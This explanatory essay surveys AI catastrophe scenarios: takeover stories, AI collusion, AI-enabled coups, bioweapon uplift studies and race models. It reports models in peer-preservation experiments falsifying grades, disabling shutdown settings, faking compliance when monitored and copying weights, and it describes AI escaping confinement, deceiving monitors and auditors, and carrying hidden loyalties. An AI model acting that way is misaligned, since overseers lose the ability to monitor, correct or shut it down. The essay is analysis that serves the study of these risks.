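Seven of the best-known takeover scenarios differ in how fast AI improves, how many AIs take over, and whether the misalignment is outer (the training objective was wrong) or inner (the AI learned a different goal). In the fast scenarios, AI becomes far more capable within days or months, while in the slow ones it improves over years as people use it throughout the economy.

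| Scenario | Speed | AIs that take over | Misalignment | When people can no longer reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain in a box (the classic case in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*) | Fast | One | Outer or inner | Once the AI has rapidly improved itself |
| Flash economy (Critch) | Fast | Many | Outer | By the second year, when the AIs' factories are too well defended |
| What failure looks like, part 1 (Christiano) | Slow | Many | Outer | At no single moment |
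| Another (outer) alignment failure story (Christiano) | Slow | Many | Outer | Once the AIs control the sensors and records people judge them by |
| Production web (Critch) | Slow | Many | Outer | Once the AIs can use up vital resources and nobody can stop them |
| What failure looks like, part 2 (Christiano) | Slow | Many | Inner | During a crisis, such as a war |
| Soft takeoff (Kokotajlo) | Slow | One | Outer or inner | When one AI's lead becomes decisive |

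A fast scenario needs a way for an AI to improve so suddenly that nobody has time to respond, while a slow one needs a reason for people to keep deploying dangerous systems for years, perhaps after several have visibly failed. The usual reason is competition, since a company or country that stops using AI falls behind. The AIs in slow scenarios can also be less capable, because a system that already runs factories needs less ingenuity to take over than one that starts with nothing.

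The type of misalignment matters less with one dominant AI than with many. People would lose control to an AI whose goal was to maximise production in much the same way as to one with a stranger goal, though they might bargain more easily with an AI whose goal they understood. With many AIs, the type of misalignment helps determine whether people lose control gradually or in a sudden collapse, as Christiano's two stories illustrate.

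### A brain in a box

The single-system scenario begins with an AI confined to its developer's computers, in a world much like today's. It quickly becomes better than people at every task. Its goal is wrong, through either outer or inner misalignment, though it probably understands what its developer wanted.

The AI then has to get out of confinement. The developer might release it, it might persuade an employee to release it, or it might break through the security. Once free, it improves itself further before anyone can organise a response. When it has a decisive strategic advantage, it removes people's ability to interfere.

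An AI that could do all this would still need a reason to. Joe Carlsmith (2025), in the second essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, sets out three conditions. The AI must be able to make and carry out plans, including plans to seize power. It must care about results far enough ahead for power to be useful. For example, an AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task gains little by breaking into more computers. Finally, it must prefer seizing power to its best alternative.

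Carlsmith illustrates the last condition with an employee who could steal $10 million from her company but has only an even chance of getting away with it. She might stay honest because she fears prison, thinks stealing is wrong, likes her job, or doesn't want to spend the money while on the run. An AI might have similar reasons to behave, even if it would like more power.

Most of these reasons weaken if the AI can take over easily and in many ways. It then has little reason to fear failure, and if it has a scruple about one method, it can look for another. For instance, an AI that refuses to lie might find a way to mislead people that it doesn't consider lying. To have a reason to attempt a takeover, it needs only to prefer ruling the world to its best alternative, and many goals would give it some reason to. Carlsmith thinks the argument that an AI would attempt a takeover is much less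 clear when victory isn't this easy. He also thinks that developers with good control over an AI's scruples might be able to rule out most of the routes to takeover.

Carlsmith finds it "disturbingly plausible" that the first superintelligent AI would have a decisive advantage if progress were extremely fast. But he doubts that this AI would arrive in a world like today's. Slightly weaker AIs would already exist, and its developer could use them to strengthen security and watch for suspicious behaviour. Rival projects would have strong AIs too. People would be relying on those other AIs to stay loyal, so it matters what would happen if many systems were misaligned.

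### Getting what we measure

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano argues that a surprise attack by one powerful AI is probably not how things will go wrong. His alternative has two parts, and both assume that companies, police forces and governments already use AI.

The first part is about goals that are easy to measure. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. It can't use trial and error to help Bob decide whether electing Alice would bring about the society he wants. Machine learning makes trial and error much more powerful, so Christiano expects it to favour the first kind of goal over the second. The story then unfolds roughly as follows:

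1. People give AI systems measurable substitutes for what they want, such as fewer reported crimes or higher profits.
2. For a while the results are good, and people get richer.
3. The systems find ways to improve the numbers without improving anything else. A police AI suppresses complaints, and a company's AI manipulates its customers. Investors who try to do good with their profits have advisers who trick them into thinking they have succeeded.
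4. People notice some of this, so they improve the measures and ban particular tricks. When that job becomes too complicated for them, they give it to AI systems that also pursue something measurable.
5. Countries that slow down fall behind economically and militarily. Attempts at larger reforms meet resistance from millions of systems pursuing their own simple goals.
6. People can no longer steer society, and they may never agree on when they lost control.

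Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper". It requires many systems to fail in similar ways, but no AI has to seek power for itself or share a plan with another. If only one police force used an AI that hid crimes, journalists or a neighbouring force might expose it. This would be much harder if their own AIs also gave them false reassurance.

A milder version of the third step may already be visible. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AI systems that sometimes use access keys they shouldn't, delete files or cross security boundaries to complete a difficult task. It speculates that these systems try to *appear* successful, possibly at the expense of other aims.

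Christiano's later story, the fourth in the table, shows how fixes can make the problem harder to see. A factory's AI colludes with the auditors' AI to report revenue that doesn't exist. People respond with better sensors and penalties for collusion, which prevent similar frauds and make everyone feel safer. But the systems are still trying to look good, and as they become more capable they find deceptions that the new checks miss.

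### Systems that seek influence

The second part of *What failure looks like* describes AI systems that have learned to seek influence. Training tries out a huge number of ways of making decisions and keeps those that score well. A system that seeks influence would also score well, because developers give more responsibility to systems that perform well.

Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce an influence-seeking system. Such systems could be common, because many different goals would lead an AI to seek influence, and the intended goal is a narrower target. But training changes a system gradually, so the system might learn to do roughly the right thing before it is sophisticated enough to gain anything by pretending. Christiano considers influence-seeking very plausible if developers do nothing special to prevent it. He thinks it possible, though less likely, that it would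 arise almost every time even if they tried hard to avoid it.

If many systems do seek influence, the story continues:

1. They behave well at first, since this earns them trust. Giving more responsibility to systems that seem trustworthy rewards them for seeming so.
2. People build automated monitors to catch them. The monitors work only while they can outthink the systems they watch, and they may have learned to seek influence themselves.
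3. A few systems fail openly. An automated company takes the money and runs, or a police AI defends itself against being shut down. If people are good at stopping small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that would persuade them to change course.
4. Society comes to depend on AI so heavily that it could not recover if many systems failed together. Christiano calls this a *correlated automation failure*.
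5. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack disrupts some of the systems, and their failures disrupt others. Systems that had behaved well now have more to gain by securing influence for the aftermath than by continuing to cooperate.
6. People are left with influence-seeking systems that are probably too sophisticated to remove.

This is Christiano's "going out with a bang", though he also describes a quieter version in which military leaders give an order and nobody carries it out. They try to respond, but they depend on the same automated systems to do so. One commenter complained that Christiano's telling of the two stories led readers to overlook the force involved. The commenter argued that if AIs can hold power against human objections, any effective army must by then be robotic.

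Another commenter described how a world with many AIs could end up with one. AIs might be able to merge by combining their goals, which would let a company or a whole economy grow without the usual difficulty of coordinating people. A country that allowed this would gain an advantage over more cautious ones. Eventually a single AI would run its economy and become strong enough to turn on everyone. Christiano replied that the details could differ in many ways, including this one, without changing the broad outline. Merging would change who could stop the takeover, though, because no independent AIs would be left inside that economy.

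Christiano also thinks that, if progress were fast enough, similar problems would arise inside one AI laboratory before AI had spread through the economy. A single system could learn to please its supervisors with false reports, or behave well until it was powerful enough to stop doing so. The correlated failure in the second story would still need many systems, or many copies of one system.

### Alone, together or at the same time

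Whether there is one dominant AI or many, any AI can learn the wrong goal, hide it during tests and perhaps escape from its developer's computers without help. The scenarios differ once the AI has to survive being discovered, overcome opposition and keep control. It can do this alone if it has a decisive advantage, but otherwise it needs other AIs to act too.

Carlsmith calls a takeover *unilateral* if one AI is enough and *multilateral* if it takes several. He divides multilateral takeovers into coordinated and uncoordinated ones, according to whether the AIs work together.

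| Type | What the other AIs must be like | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | Unable or unwilling to stop the first | Brain in a box |
| Coordinated | Misaligned, able to work together, and better off doing so than siding with people | The AIs in the flash economy agree to divide up the Earth |
| Uncoordinated | Misaligned, and turning against people before they have dealt with the first AI | The cascade in *What failure looks like*, part 2 |

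In a coordinated takeover, an AI that monitors another might approve actions it knows to be dangerous. The two might not need to exchange messages if each could predict what the other would do, but they would need a reason to cooperate. AIs with different goals would have to share the gains, and each might do better by making a deal with people.

Carlsmith counts every running copy of a model as a separate AI. Copies are more likely than unrelated AIs to want the same things, but he notes that each copy might still want power for itself, as clones of an egoist would. OpenAI's agents did cooperate in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, though some refused to take part.

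An uncoordinated takeover needs no agreement among the AIs, but they have to turn against people at around the same time. Suppose one company's model turns against people, and they ask a second company's model to help stop it. If the second model also turns against them, they may lose control even though neither AI helped the other. If it does so only several years later, people will probably have dealt with the first model and may have learned how to prevent a repeat. In Christiano's second story, timing is not a problem because a crisis gives many systems a reason to act at once. His first story fits neither kind of takeover very well, because its systems can gain control of society by doing the jobs people gave them.

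Rivalry among misaligned AIs could also make a slow takeover harder, because an AI planning to remake the world would have to contend with others that want to remake it differently. Suppose its chance of overpowering humanity doubles every year, but the number of equally strong rivals it must defeat afterward triples. Waiting would make it less likely to end up in control, so it might attack early and probably fail, giving people a warning. AIs with the same goal would have less reason to hurry, because a victory by any one of them could achieve that goal.

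### A ten percent chance of alignment

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein prefer many superintelligent AIs, each with a ten percent chance of sharing humanity's values, to one such AI. Their argument works only if the AIs' chances of being aligned are largely independent and a small aligned minority is enough to protect people.

We can test both premises on a hypothetical world of twenty equally powerful AIs. The first column of probabilities below assumes the twenty are independent. The second assumes four developers have five AIs each, and that each developer's five are either all aligned or all misaligned. The last assumes all twenty share the same goals.

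| Aligned AIs needed | Twenty independent AIs | Four groups of five | All twenty alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 88% | 34% | 10% |
| At least 3 | 32% | 34% | 10% |
| At least 5 | 4% | 34% | 10% |
| At least 10 | Under 0.01% | 5% | 10% |

If each AI has about a 10 percent chance of being aligned, and one aligned AI is enough to protect humanity, twenty independent AIs are far safer than a single one. If protection takes five aligned AIs, twenty are less safe than one, because the chance that at least five are aligned is only about 4 percent. If all twenty are alike, either all of them are aligned or none are, so the number needed makes no difference.

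The table also shows that independence can be a disadvantage. When protecting people takes five aligned AIs, four groups of five do much better than twenty independent systems, because one successful developer supplies all five. When it takes half of the AIs, people would be better off if all the AIs were alike. Independence makes it more likely that a few AIs will be aligned, but very unlikely that most will be.

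The threshold matters even more in a larger population. With 100 independent AIs, the chance that at least 5 percent are aligned is about 98 percent, but the chance that at least a quarter are is less than one in 50,000. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein write that humanity may survive if a "critical mass" of the AIs is aligned, but they don't specify how large that is. Their argument works only if the critical mass is below about a tenth of the population, or if people make up the difference by forming coalitions with AIs that don't share their values.

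How many of the AIs must be aligned depends on what a misaligned one can do alone. If any one of the twenty could kill everybody before the others reacted, all twenty would have to be aligned. Even if each AI independently had a 99 percent chance of being aligned, there would be an 18 percent chance that at least one was not, compared with 1 percent for a single AI. If it took all twenty to overpower humanity, a single aligned AI could prevent the takeover by refusing to join.

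These calculations give every AI equal power, though an aligned AI with half the world's computing power could achieve more than five weak ones. They also treat the single dominant AI as if it were chosen at random. If setting an AI's goals carefully takes time, and the first AI built becomes dominant, careless developers' AIs are more likely to dominate. The chance that the dominant AI is aligned would then be below 10 percent, which strengthens the case for having several AIs.

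### Do AIs from different developers share faults?

How independent the AIs would be depends largely on how developers make them. Carlsmith expects copies of one model to be aligned or misaligned together. He thinks some of this correlation probably extends to later versions of the model and to models that other companies train in similar ways. If two companies use very different methods, a fault in one company's AI is a weaker reason to distrust the other's.

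In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), Potter and colleagues tested whether an AI would protect another AI from being shut down, and found this misbehaviour in models from six developers. The eight models tested included OpenAI's GPT 5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and three Chinese models.

In some tests, the model had to grade another AI agent's work, which was bad enough that an honest grade would lead to the agent's shutdown. In others, it had to clear files from a server that held the other agent's *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model. The model also had access to records of how well the two had worked together. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), Dawn Song, who led the research, said the prompt did not mention protecting the other agent.

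All eight models misbehaved to protect the other agent. They introduced errors into their reports, changed the setting that allowed the shutdown, pretended to comply when they expected monitoring, or copied the weights to another server. The rate varied widely and reached 99 percent at its highest. Models protected cooperative agents more often, but they also protected some they recognised as uncooperative.

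A later replication, *Peer preservation in LLMs* (2026), repeated the tests that had produced statistically significant results on five of the eight models. It confirmed the direction of the effect in most scenarios but not its size. The rates for GPT 5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the original rates, while some rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. The original team also got different results when it ran Gemini again with the same set-up, so Google may have changed the model in the meantime.

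These results are evidence against assuming that AIs from different developers fail independently. Six developers produced models with the same fault, so a monitor bought from a competitor may have it too. But when the replication gave the models more time to reason, Gemini 3 Flash protected the other agent more often, while GPT 5.2 and Kimi K2.5 did so less often. A change that reduces the problem in one model might therefore worsen it in another.

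The evidence that AIs take one another's side is weaker. The replication also tested four models with the other agent replaced by a human employee who would lose their job after a bad grade. The models protected the human about as much as they had protected the AI, which suggests that they were not acting out of loyalty to other AIs. The replication doesn't identify the protected agent's developer, so it can't show that one company's model would side with a rival's.

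A coordinated takeover would require much more than this. The AIs would have to want power, expect to share it and stick to a plan, whereas these models were protecting another AI in an artificial test. Still, a monitor that inflates grades is a poor safeguard, whatever its reason. The models also did not always act out of confusion. In 99 percent of the cases where Kimi K2.5 misbehaved, an automated classifier judged that its written reasoning recognised the conflict with its instructions and justified ignoring them.

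Training did not clearly remove the tendency in OLMo-3-7B, the one model the replication could follow through training. The developers of this small model publish versions from successive stages, and across three of them the combined rate of misbehaviour stayed at around 16 percent. The rate of copying weights fell from 9.1 to 2.8 percent, while that of pretending to comply under monitoring rose from 0.7 to 5.0 percent. Larger models may respond differently. But if several developers tested only for copied weights, they could all conclude that their training had worked while their models were learning to behave better only when monitored.

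## Misuse by many people or by one controller

An AI with no hidden goals can still do great harm if it obeys the wrong person. If millions of people have access to a powerful AI, the main worry is that a few of them will use it for mass killing. The main worry shifts to a seizure of power if one person or a small group controls the strongest AI. Both dangers depend on how many people or groups can direct a dangerous AI, whoever built it.

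### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. The balls can't be put back, because people can't un-invent things. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Bostrom's main example is an alternative history in which anyone could make an atomic bomb from glass, metal and a battery. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Only nine states have nuclear weapons and, as far as anyone knows, no private group has ever had one. In the alternative history, a government could try to keep the method secret, but physicists elsewhere would rediscover it, and no police force could confiscate all the glass.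 Bostrom expects that hundreds of people would each destroy a city, out of hatred, for ransom, because of delusions, or just to see what would happen.

Bostrom's *vulnerable world hypothesis* is that, if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation, he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. In the default condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everyone condemns, the world can't reliably solve coordination problems between states, and people's motives vary so widely that some would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these people the *apocalyptic residual*.

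He regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the residual and could not be deterred. In a world of eight billion people, that is more than 8,000. The concern is that AI might give them the means, which almost all of them now lack.

A weapon could end civilisation even if it were harder to make than the imaginary bomb. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. But if the same team could produce a pathogen that killed billions after a single release, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably end within a few years, because only one team would have to succeed.

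### How risk grows with access

Let *n* be the number of people or groups able to cause a catastrophe, and *q* the chance that any one of them does so in a given year. If they act independently, the chance that nobody does is (1 − *q*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

The table uses an invented value for *q* of 1 in 10,000.

| People or groups able to cause a catastrophe | Chance of at least one catastrophe in a year |
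|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 100,000 | Over 99.9% |

In the formula, a good defence would lower *q* rather than appear as a separate term. If the defence stopped nine in ten attempts, 10,000 people would pose about the same risk as 1,000 would without it. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, the research organisation RAND recommends several layers of defence against biological weapons, including restricted access to AI, screening of precursors and detection of misuse. Bostrom suggested in 2019 that a few closely monitored companies should make DNA to order, so that nobody else needs to own a synthesis machine. Homeland Security Newswire lists a report in *Science* that the United States has imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA.

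Deterrence also lowers *q*, but only for people who care about being caught. Bostrom argues that even certain punishment would not stop the apocalyptic residual.

The attempts may not be independent either, because everyone's chance of success may depend on the same unknown fact, such as whether amateurs can make the weapon at all. Suppose there is an even chance that they can't (*q* = 0) and an even chance that *q* is 1 in 5,000. The average is still 1 in 10,000, but the chance that at least one of 10,000 people succeeds falls from 63 to about 43 percent.

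The formula also assumes that one success is enough to cause devastation. If it took five in the same year, the risk would be about 0.4 percent with 10,000 people and about 97 percent with 100,000. Widening access can therefore seem safe for a long time and then become dangerous quickly.

Reducing the number of people who want to cause a catastrophe may help less than the formula implies. Under the formula, halving the number of attackers from 10,000 to 5,000 lowers the risk from 63 to 39 percent. But Bostrom estimates that halving this group, which he calls the apocalyptic residual, would reduce this kind of risk by only 5 or 10 percent. He doesn't know whether a new weapon would require one attacker or many thousands, and halving the group helps only if the number required falls between the old total and the new one.

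### Evidence on biological and cyber uplift

AI could increase both *n* and *q*. Researchers measure its *uplift*, which is how much better people do with AI than without it.

The uplift looks large on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult problems from eight sets relevant to biological weapons, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with access to several language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four sets with an available comparison, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models often did better alone than with a novice, which suggests that the novices were not using them well.

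*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test, in the laboratory. The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone (76 people) or the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI (77 people). Over eight weeks in mid-2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received no protocols and had to choose their own materials. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

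Four of the 77 people with the models (5.2 percent) completed the three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6 percent). The clearest sign of a benefit was in growing human cells, where 69 percent succeeded with the models and 55 percent without. That difference fell just short of statistical significance. The group with the models also did better on 21 of the 22 smaller steps the researchers tracked.

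After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the results from all five tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. If the same ratio applied to *q*, the yearly risk from 1,000 people would rise from 9.5 to about 13 percent, or to 23 percent at the top of the interval. We can't tell from the trial whether it would apply, because the participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the steps into a complete project.

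The trial could also have missed a substantial effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the other group to complete the central tasks. Because so few people in either group completed them, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

Newer models may help more. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports that the models in the trial often gave participants wrong advice. For example, a mid-2025 model recommended the wrong DNA fragments for one task, while a 2026 model recommended the right ones. Some of the failures may therefore have come from bad advice rather than a lack of practical skill. Only another trial could show how many novices would succeed with better advice.

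Biosecurity researchers disagree about how much a lack of practical skill protects against misuse. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that inexperience is a weak barrier because the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The trial gives their argument some support, since more than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without AI or a teacher. But over 90 percent of both groups failed to complete the central tasks.

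Trained scientists may gain more from AI than novices do. Lianhe Zaobao's *AI makes biological weapons easier to develop* reports that Anthropic recently disclosed five cases of banned use that might have supported biological weapons work, including research on making human viruses more infectious. The users were scientists outside the United States. *Fears of a new biological arms race with AI*, the Greek site Enikos's summary of a *New York Times* analysis, reports that some of the requests appeared to come from state laboratories. It also quotes the Stanford biologist Drew Endy, who considers the effect of today's chatbots on biosecurity risk "relatively limited", though this may change as specialised biology models develop. A state laboratory is far more likely to succeed than an amateur, so using the same *q* for everyone could hide where most of the risk lies.

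Tests of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks are a poor measure of how much it helps a beginner. GLM-5.3 developed attacks on Firefox for about $1,000 each, which shows that the work can be cheap, but not how much skill the person directing the model needed. That skill may matter less as AI systems do more by themselves. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without any human attacker guiding them.

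### What open weights do to safeguards

A company that runs a model on its own computers can train it to refuse dangerous requests, monitor what users ask and close accounts, as Anthropic did in the five cases. Once people download a model's weights, its developer can't see what they ask it or take it back. The Australian researcher David Heslop told reporters that this makes such models hard for platforms to restrict.

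A downloaded model keeps its training to refuse requests, but users can try to remove that training by fine-tuning, which means training the model further on their own examples. Leaving weapons material out of the original training data is harder to undo, because a user would have to find the material and train the model on it.

An open release removes more protection if the safeguards worked well before. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, 89.6 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. If malicious users also have little difficulty, an open release may add little to what they can learn, but they no longer risk detection. Hong and colleagues used models without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous content, so their results may be closer to what a downloaded model of similar ability would provide.

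Open models trail the best closed ones by some months, so restricting a closed model can give defenders that much time to prepare. Bostrom thinks even a short delay can help. For example, laboratories can screen the people they hire while only a few specialists can use a new technology.

### From surveillance to seizure of power

Bostrom's more general answer to widespread destructive power is to watch everyone. He imagines each person wearing a tag with cameras and microphones, while AI looks for signs that somebody is preparing an attack. At about $140 per person a year, this would cost less than 1 percent of world output. The world would also need strong global governance, because attackers could take refuge in any country that refused to take part.

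Bostrom acknowledges that these powers could protect a despot from rebellion. He also warns that a world government captured by a harmful ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. He doesn't say whether the benefits would outweigh these dangers.

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar consider how the head of a government, an army or an AI company could use AI to seize control of a country. They assume that future AI will surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, strategy and hacking.

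Today even a dictator depends on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. Over 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but mature democracies rarely have them because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. A leader who could replace soldiers, officials and workers with AI would no longer need their consent. For example, an army facing a foreign threat might hurriedly buy robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, without deciding which to obey when the two conflict.

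The AI might also have a hidden loyalty. Suppose the head of an AI company has replaced its researchers with obedient AI systems and orders them to make the next model secretly loyal to him. Each model then designs its successor to have the same loyalty, until the army buys drones that pass every test but will obey him in a coup. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", AI systems that hide a goal until they can act on it. This makes a hidden loyalty more plausible, but it doesn't show that one could survive several generations of models and an army's inspections.

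A third danger is that only a few people will have access to the most capable AI. They could have millions of copies looking for flaws in military software, planning a political campaign, or designing weapons to be built in a factory with no human workers to raise the alarm. They might need to control only part of the army, because some coups have succeeded with a few battalions that could stop the others from intervening.

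These dangers reinforce one another. A president with sole access to a superhuman adviser could ask it how to get the army to accept robots that obey only him. Hidden loyalties in a company's models would also be much harder to find if no outsider had an AI good enough to inspect them.

Forethought recommends that armies buy AI from several independent developers and that no single person command enough of it to stage a coup. It also wants developers to share powerful capabilities, but because this could make misuse by many people more likely, it proposes different rules for different capabilities. Most people could have AI that helps with political strategy, while those who protect critical systems would get hacking tools before anyone else. Several government bodies would oversee weapons research, and the public would have no access to it. The most dangerous capabilities may be safest with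 a few holders, rather than one or many.

### How control could become permanent

Dictatorships can end when the ruler dies, supporters desert, the public rebels or a foreign power intervenes. AI could make most of these events less likely to end one. If AI systems that obeyed the ruler did the work, strikes would achieve little, and the ruler could replace even the people who had helped with the coup. AI systems don't age, so they could continue to enforce the same policies after the ruler's death.

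Foreign powers would then be the main remaining check. Forethought, drawing on *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, argues that a regime with global dominance could make its control permanent, but outsiders could prevent this if the regime controlled only one country. A coup in the country with the most advanced AI would be especially dangerous, because rapid progress might let that country dominate all the others.

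The ruler would also need an AI they could trust. In a discussion of *AI-enabled coups* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter argued that a person who relies on AI to seize power makes it very easy for a misaligned AI to take that power for itself, because the person can't easily use other people to keep the AI under control.

### Comparing the two dangers

If one person controls the strongest AI and has a 10 percent chance of abusing it in a given year, and *q* is still 1 in 10,000, the risk equals that from about 1,054 independent people (ln 0.9 ÷ ln 0.9999). Sharing the AI among fewer people than that is less likely to end in catastrophe than leaving it with the sole controller. The break-even number would be about 100 if the controller's chance of abuse were 1 percent, and about 6,900 if it were 50 percent.

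In this example, the controller is a thousand times more likely to abuse the AI than each of the others. That may be reasonable, because only somebody with very unusual values would release a pathogen that could kill billions, while an ambitious person with ordinary motives might want to rule a country.

The comparison also depends on how long the danger lasts. If the controller is tempted only once, the total risk is 10 percent, but if 1,054 people keep their access for ten years, the total risk is about 65 percent. The harms also differ, since a pandemic might kill billions of people but leave the survivors free to rebuild, while a coup might kill few people but permanently end self-government.

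States have monopolised nuclear weapons for decades without all becoming tyrannies, which is good evidence that a government can keep a weapon from the public without giving one person unchecked power. But nuclear weapons are of little use for collecting taxes or arresting judges, and a president needs many people to maintain and launch them. An AI that could do the work of soldiers and officials would remove much of the protection these limits provide. The comparison is more reassuring for a narrow capability, such as designing one kind of pathogen.

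Spreading AI among several powers does not rule out coups, because each power could have one at home. Forethought thinks the risk is much higher with a single leading project but still serious with several. If the leaders of five countries each had an independent 10 percent chance of using AI to seize power, there would be a 41 percent chance that at least one succeeded, but only a 1 in 100,000 chance that all five did. The countries that stayed free could shelter refugees and resist the new regime's expansion. The five countries would have much less protection if their armies had all bought their AI from the same company, because a hidden loyalty in that AI could give the head of the company control of all five armies.

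## Races and accidents among developers and states

A government that expects a rival to dominate it with AI has a reason to build the same AI first, even if that leaves less time for testing. Like the managers who released a faulty grid system to beat a competitor, the government may prefer a risky AI of its own to a safe one controlled by its rival. The number of rivals affects how much risk they will take. In the models below, the rivals are developers, and in the later arguments about superintelligence, they are states.

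### The race model

Many later papers build on the model that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman set out in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, *c*, drawn at random from between 0 and some maximum, μ. Each also chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, whatever safety levels the losers chose.

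A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its *enmity* towards the other teams. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, both know this, and their enmity is 0.5. If the stronger team chose a safety level of 0.9, the weaker one could win by choosing a level just under 0.5. It would do so, because winning that way would be worth almost 0.5 to it, while letting the stronger team win would be worth 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The stronger team can prevent this by lowering its safety level to 0.8. The weaker team would then need a level below 0.4 to win, which would be worth less to it than the 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 it gets by letting the stronger team win. The stronger team therefore wins, with a 20 percent chance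 of disaster.

When the teams know each other's capabilities, the winner's safety level is the capability gap between the top two teams divided by their enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If the gap in this example were 0.1 instead of 0.4, the risk would be 80 percent.

Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for the average risk across all the capabilities the teams might have. The table shows the results for μ = 2, where the largest possible gap in capability is twice what a team could gain by abandoning safety altogether.

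| Teams | Enmity | Risk if no team knows any capability | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if all know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Extra teams and extra enmity between them predictably add to the danger. Less obviously, knowing rivals' progress can add to it too. A team that knows a rival is close behind has a strong reason to cut its precautions. A team that doesn't know where anyone stands has less reason to, because giving up safety would have only an average chance of changing the result.

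Both patterns have exceptions. If capability matters much more than precautions (μ = 10, with an enmity of 1) and each team knows only its own strength, the risk is about 1.3 percent with two teams and 0.5 percent with five. Here only weak teams skimp on precautions, and a weak team is less likely to come first among five teams than among two. When capability matters little and enmity is low, teams that know everyone's strength can also be safer than teams that know only their own.

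*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the model to calculate each team's expected gain. Two teams with an enmity of 1 that know each other's capabilities face a 42 percent risk, and each wins half the time, so the race is worth about 0.29 to each. If both took complete precautions, it would be worth 0.5. A *windfall clause* is a company's promise to share any extraordinarily large profits. It might work like a reduction in enmity, because losing the race would be less bad for a team.

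### Races with many steps

The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose their precautions once, and a disaster is equally bad for all of them. *To regulate or not* (2019) changes both assumptions. Development takes many steps, and a team that skips its safety procedures saves their cost and moves faster. At one and a half times the normal speed, it would finish 30 steps in the time a careful team needs for 20. Only the team that skips the procedures bears the resulting risk of disaster.

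This can make it in a team's own interest to be careful. Suppose two careful teams would each have an even chance of winning. If one skipped its tests, it would be sure to finish first but would have a 60 percent chance of ruining its own project. It would win only 40 percent of the time, so it would do better to test. If the chance of ruin were 30 percent, it would win 70 percent of the time and do better to skip the tests. Which model is more realistic depends on the accident. A leak of customers' data mostly hurts the company responsible, but an AI that escapes all human control endangers everyone.

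*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment with a similar race, in which people responded to their opponent's previous choice and those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader that is far enough ahead can be completely safe because the others have nothing to gain by taking risks. If real companies take risks when they fall behind, a large lead gives less protection than the model predicts. However, the participants were playing a game, and a company that risks a real disaster may be more cautious.

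### A race that defeats its own purpose

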